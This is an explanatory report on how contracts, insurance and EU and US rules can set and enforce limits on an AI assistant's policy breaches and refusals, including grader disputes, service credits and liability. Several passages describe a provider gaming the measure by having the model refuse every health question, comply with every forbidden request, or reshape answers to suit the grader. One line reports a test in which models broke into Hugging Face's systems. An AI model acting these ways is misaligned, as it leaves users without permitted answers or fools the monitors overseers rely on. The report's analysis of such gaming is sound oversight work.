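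A few borderline verdicts could settle the outcome. When the assistant is at its limit, its grader flags 1.089% of conversations, most of them wrongly. Say the provider and the operator each read the same 500 flagged conversations. They agree that 25 are breaches and 445 are not, and disagree about the other 30. The breach rate among all conversations, leaving out those the grader missed, is then

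25 ÷ 500 × 1.089% = 0.054%

if the provider is right about all 30, and 0.120% if the operator is. The parties agree on 94% of the conversations and still can't agree on whether the provider met the target.

A provider and its customer can prevent many disputes over how to classify the service's responses by labelling a few hundred difficult examples together before they sign the contract. They can then attach the labelled examples to the contract as precedents. An agreed set of test prompts would help more, because either side could rerun it to check the result. But a provider that has the prompts can train on them, so an independent party should hold them.

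The contract can also specify the grader's exact model version, its instructions, the policy version and the number of times it grades each conversation. The grader should be an open-weight model, so that both sides can keep a copy until any dispute is over. Its count then becomes the agreed measure even when individual verdicts are wrong, so the limit has to allow for those errors. An intended breach rate of 0.1% would appear in this contract as a flag rate of 1.089%. The main drawback is that the provider can reduce its count by changing the style of its answers to suit the grader.

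People have to decide the disputes that remain. Under Anthropic's terms, the parties have 45 days to settle a dispute informally, after which either can take it to arbitration, in Dublin for customers in most of Europe and in San Francisco for everyone else. The 45 days are longer than the assistant's budget period, and a full arbitration over 30 conversations could easily cost more than the credit. In company takeovers, buyers and sellers often send disputed accounts to an independent accountant, whose decision on that narrow question is binding. Similarly, a third reviewer could read only the 30 disputed conversations. The parties should draw this reviewer at random from an agreed list, because some experts are consistently stricter than others.

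### Meeting a target without improving the service

Once money depends on a measurement, people may find ways to improve the number without improving the service. Suppose the contract limits refusals to 1% of conversations. Of the assistant's 100,000 daily conversations, 500 contain a forbidden request. The model refuses 450 of those and 995 harmless requests, so its refusal rate is about 1.4%. The provider could meet the target by making the model better at recognising harmless requests. It could also have the model fulfil every forbidden request, which would leave 995 refusals, just under the limit.

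A limit on breaches creates the opposite temptation. If 60 of the day's 100 breaches come from 5,000 questions about health, the provider can cut the total to 40 by making the model refuse every health question. About 4,940 people a day would then lose an acceptable answer.

Participants in the NIST workshops described this problem as Goodhart's law: a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it to control behaviour. Public services offer well-documented examples. In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that inspectors found about a third of the services had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours of arrival, and some left patients waiting in ambulances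 outside so that the four hours would not begin.

Other organisations have exploited the choice of when to count results. A US job training programme rewarded local training agencies according to how many trainees had jobs on leaving the programme. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, found that the agencies chose when to report that trainees had left, so as to increase their awards, and that this made the training less effective.

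Targets can also improve performance. Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, found that waiting times fell dramatically under the English four-hour target, with no evidence of the harmful side effects they tested for. The target seems to have produced both real improvement and some cheating, and a contract for AI services could well produce both too.

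The best protection for the assistant is to set separate limits on over-refusal and harmful compliance, as Microsoft does with the two kinds of spam filter error. Fulfilling every forbidden request would raise harmful compliance from 10% to 100%, and refusing every health question would raise over-refusal by about five percentage points, so either trick would be obvious.

Paired limits still leave gaps. A model can give a vague, unhelpful answer that neither refuses nor breaches the policy. The operator can transfer difficult conversations to human staff and leave them out of the denominator. Intercom, a customer service software company, has charged $0.99 for each query that its chatbot Fin resolves. It counts a query as resolved if the customer says it was or leaves without asking for more help, and some of those who leave will have given up. Asking a random sample of users whether they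 got what they needed would expose much of this. Bevan and Hood also recommend making assessment less predictable, which the operator could do by choosing some of each month's indicators after the month has ended.

The form of the penalty also affects the provider's incentives. If the provider owes a fixed credit once the breach rate passes 0.1%, it has no further financial reason to keep the rate from rising to 0.5% in the same month. A penalty for each additional breach preserves that incentive, but it also gives the parties a financial reason to dispute every borderline verdict.

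### What a service credit is worth

Suppose the operator pays two cents per conversation, or $60,000 a month, and its contract applies AWS's scale of credits to policy breaches. If the breach rate doubles for a month, the assistant produces 3,000 extra breaches, and the operator might get the lowest credit, 10%, which is $6,000, or $2 per extra breach. If preventing those breaches would have cost $10,000, the provider saves money by paying the credit instead. Even a full refund of $60,000 would be small compared with the harm from one seriously wrong dose of a child's medicine.

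AWS normally applies service credits only to future Bedrock bills, so a customer who leaves after a failure may get nothing. Unless another agreement provides otherwise, the credit is the customer's "sole and exclusive remedy".

A customer who can claim damages may recover more, though usually only up to a cap. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and other indirect losses, and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. For the assistant, the cap would be $720,000. The operator would first have to show that Anthropic had broken the contract, which is difficult when the contract provides the answers "as is".

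Credits are useful partly because they add up across customers. If the same faulty update affected 1,000 customers as large as the assistant's operator, the provider would owe them a total of $6 million for the month. Credits also require no proof of loss, which suits failures too small to take to court. They work best as a modest incentive and can be raised if they are too low, but they do not compensate for injury.

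A person the assistant harms would not receive the credit, because the contract is between the provider and the operator. That person would generally have to rely on negligence, consumer or product liability law, and would probably make a claim against the operator first. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that it was not liable for what the chatbot told people, and awarded the passenger about C$812.

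An operator's contract with its model provider determines whether it can recover such a payment. Anthropic's terms include an indemnity, a promise to cover the cost of other people's claims, but only for claims that the service or its outputs infringe intellectual property rights. The customer must cover claims against Anthropic that relate to the customer's data or to use that breaks the rules. If an injured user sued over medical advice, the assistant's operator would therefore probably bear the cost.

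The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, will give injured people a more direct way to claim compensation. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers can be liable for injuries from a defective product even if they weren't negligent, and they can't exclude that liability by contract. Courts will still have to decide when a wrong answer makes an AI system defective. A breach rate above the promised limit could be useful evidence of a defect, but a rate below it would not necessarily protect the manufacturer.

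### Termination, notice and fixed versions

The right to leave can put more pressure on a provider than a credit. Losing the assistant's operator would cost the provider $60,000 a month, ten times the lowest credit. Under Anthropic's standard terms, a customer can leave at any time, while Anthropic has to give 30 days' notice. A customer who has committed to buying capacity in advance would need a specific right to leave without penalty, for example after two consecutive months above the breach limit. An operator that leaves still has to rewrite and retest its prompts for another model.

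Customers also need advance notice of changes. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of most changes to its terms and prices, but this commitment would not have covered the load balancing change of August 2025 that sent more requests to the wrong servers. Consumers had even less warning when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, after they protested.

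A right to a fixed model version, like the one in OpenAI's Scale Tier, prevents such surprises for as long as the provider keeps that version in service. Claude Fable 5 went out of service within weeks of its launch in June 2026, so the right's value depends on the provider's commitment to keep the model running. A fixed version also keeps its faults, and the operator will want the provider to block a newly published jailbreak at once.

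A reasonable contract could therefore allow emergency safety fixes with immediate notice, but require the provider to run the old and new versions side by side for 30 days before any other change. With 1,000 accurately graded conversations a day, the operator would have time to detect a doubling of ordinary breaches and object, but not to detect a doubling of serious ones.

### Can providers guarantee their outputs?

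Strauss (2026) argues in *Enterprise AI has a trust problem* that business customers need contractual guarantees about AI outputs rather than best efforts. Existing contracts lend this some support. Microsoft's promise about spam is one example, and another is Anthropic's indemnity for intellectual property claims, which is exempt from the general cap on liability. Anthropic has therefore accepted potentially large costs for one property of outputs that it can't check individually. It limits the risk by excluding, for example, outputs that the customer has modified or combined with other technology. A safety warranty could contain similar exclusions.

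The comparison is imperfect. Intellectual property claims are fairly rare, and a court or a settlement decides what each is worth. The assistant is allowed 3,000 policy breaches a month, most of them too minor for anyone to sue over.

Insurers have also begun to cover AI performance. Munich Re has offered such insurance since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla launched a policy, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%. Like an SLO, such a policy depends on a measured baseline and a threshold, but the insurer pays for the resulting losses rather than just a share of the monthly bill.

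Insurers may want regular tests before they take on this risk. Desai describes a joint scheme from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the AI insurance company AIUC, which combines a conventional audit of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests are much better than a single test, but they could still miss problems like those in Claude Code in 2026, which began on 4 March and were over by 20 April.

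Other insurers are moving away from AI risk. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One concern in the industry is that a single faulty model could cause losses for thousands of customers at once, whereas insurers can normally rely on most customers not having losses at the same time.

Providers have good reasons to disclaim responsibility. The operator writes the system prompt, connects the tools and chooses the users, and any of these can cause a breach. Monitoring also depends on the particular use, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier to common tools and standards. Operators could also cheat. If a jailbreak worked once in 100 attempts, an operator could send 300 requests, produce about three breaches and claim compensation for them.

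Price is another obstacle. Suppose the provider promised to pay the assistant's operator $500 for every serious breach. At the limit of 30 a month, this would cost $15,000, a quarter of the monthly bill. The provider could perhaps recover that by charging half a cent more per conversation. Paying the same amount for each of the 3,000 ordinary breaches would cost $1.5 million, or 25 times the bill.

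A guarantee therefore seems feasible for a narrow task with an agreed check, such as whether an order was really cancelled, or for a small class of serious failures with limited compensation. A general warranty that a chatbot will never give a harmful answer would be either very expensive or full of exceptions. But the providers' reasons for refusing guarantees apply mainly to outcomes that depend on the customer. They are much less persuasive as reasons for refusing to give notice of changes, keep a fixed version available or maintain results on an agreed set of tests, because the provider controls all three.

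### What European law adds

No major public rule on AI monitoring sets a maximum rate of refusals, false statements or policy breaches. Some of them contain other numbers, or require somebody else to choose one:

| Rule or document | Who it applies to | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Reporting deadlines of 2, 10 and 15 days |
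| EU model clauses | Public buyers who choose to use them | Accuracy levels that the parties agree |
| US memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 | Federal agencies and, through contracts, their suppliers | No limit on bad answers |
| NIST's report on monitoring | Nobody, as it is not a regulation | None |
| White House accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Dates for auditors and standards |

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to check, for as long as the system is in use, that it still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must do this by collecting and analysing data on the system's performance, following a written plan. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring or credit scoring and some safety components of regulated products, but not normally a general customer assistant.

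One of those requirements, in Article 15, is fairly close to an SLO. The provider must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state the level and the method of measurement in the instructions for use. The Act does not specify a minimum, so a provider could state a modest figure and monitor against that, although a regulator might object that the figure was not appropriate.

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authorities. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. One incident is enough to require a report, as with the assistant's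 critical level. But the rule would not cover a tripling of rude remarks or wrongly refused questions, because no single case is serious enough.

EU law on medical devices already has a rule for that kind of problem. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could affect the balance of a device's benefits and risks. They specify in advance how they will identify such an increase. This rule closely resembles the baseline alarms in a monitoring plan and would be a sensible model for AI regulators. However, it lets manufacturers choose the method, and they would have some reason to choose an insensitive one.

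The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's main obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists separately, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high risk AI systems* records that the same amendments brought forward Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting, to 2 August 2026 for AI in one group of regulated products. These providers apparently have to monitor their systems' compliance with requirements that do not yet apply. Incident reporting makes more sense in the meantime, because providers can report serious harm, such as a death, before requirements such as accuracy targets apply.

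The Act has separate rules for companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models, and these companies must also report serious incidents. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that OpenAI had to report the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, but that companies may not have to report similar incidents in future.

These companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by DG CNECT, the European Commission's technology department, explains that the code requires them to assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring risks, and for providing assurance. Separating monitoring from assurance is useful because the people who produce a figure should not be the only ones who check it. But an internal audit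 team can provide assurance, so the code does not remove the company's interest in a favourable result.

Public buyers can ask for more in their contracts. In March 2025, a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission updated the EU's model clauses for buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. The clauses are voluntary. The full version follows the Act's requirements, including the one on accuracy, but leaves the parties to fill in the levels. It also gives the buyer a right to audit the supplier, a right the assistant's operator would have to negotiate for itself.

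### American procurement and the White House accord

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which requires US federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it and monitor it afterwards. High-impact AI is AI that strongly influences decisions about people's rights or safety. Agencies must stop using it if it does not meet the memorandum's minimum practices. Rao and colleagues cite the memorandum as the source of agencies' continuous monitoring requirements.

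A companion memorandum, M-25-22, covers purchasing. Agencies are to include contract terms that let them monitor and evaluate the AI and that require suppliers to notify them before adding new AI features. The memorandum also encourages agencies to use quality assurance surveillance plans, an established part of federal contracting in which the buyer describes how it will check the supplier's work. Such a plan can include a minimum acceptable level of performance, so an agency could put the assistant's 0.1% limit there, though the memorandum doesn't require it to.

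The clearest American contract rule about what models tell people came from an executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directed agencies to require that language models answer factual questions truthfully, acknowledge uncertainty and remain ideologically neutral. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier did not comply or correct the problem in a reasonable time, the supplier has to pay the costs of taking the model out of service. This is a stronger remedy than a service credit, and it covers failures that don't show up in status codes. But the order sets no acceptable error rate and no agreed way to measure neutrality, so a supplier could find it hard to know whether it was complying, as could an agency trying to prove a breach.

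NIST's March 2026 report doesn't give operators an official number to copy into a contract. In it, Rao and colleagues list the lack of established performance baselines and thresholds among the field's unsolved problems. Participants asked for "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or a correction, and wanted to know how often to monitor and exactly what to do when an alarm goes off.

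The companies that develop the most advanced models have meanwhile agreed to outside checks. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, although President Trump called it morally binding.

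Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies later agreed to each form their internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. No date has been set for the auditors to finish. Desai points out that the accord also doesn't define who is qualified to audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could both keep the commitment with audits of very different quality.

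Even a rigorous auditor would assess whether a company's controls work, not whether 0.1% or 1% of its answers break the rules. The January standards could change that if they contain measured rates, which customers could use as a starting point for their own contracts. Stan's list of commitments includes announcing a roadmap for the controls, but it doesn't include publishing the standards.
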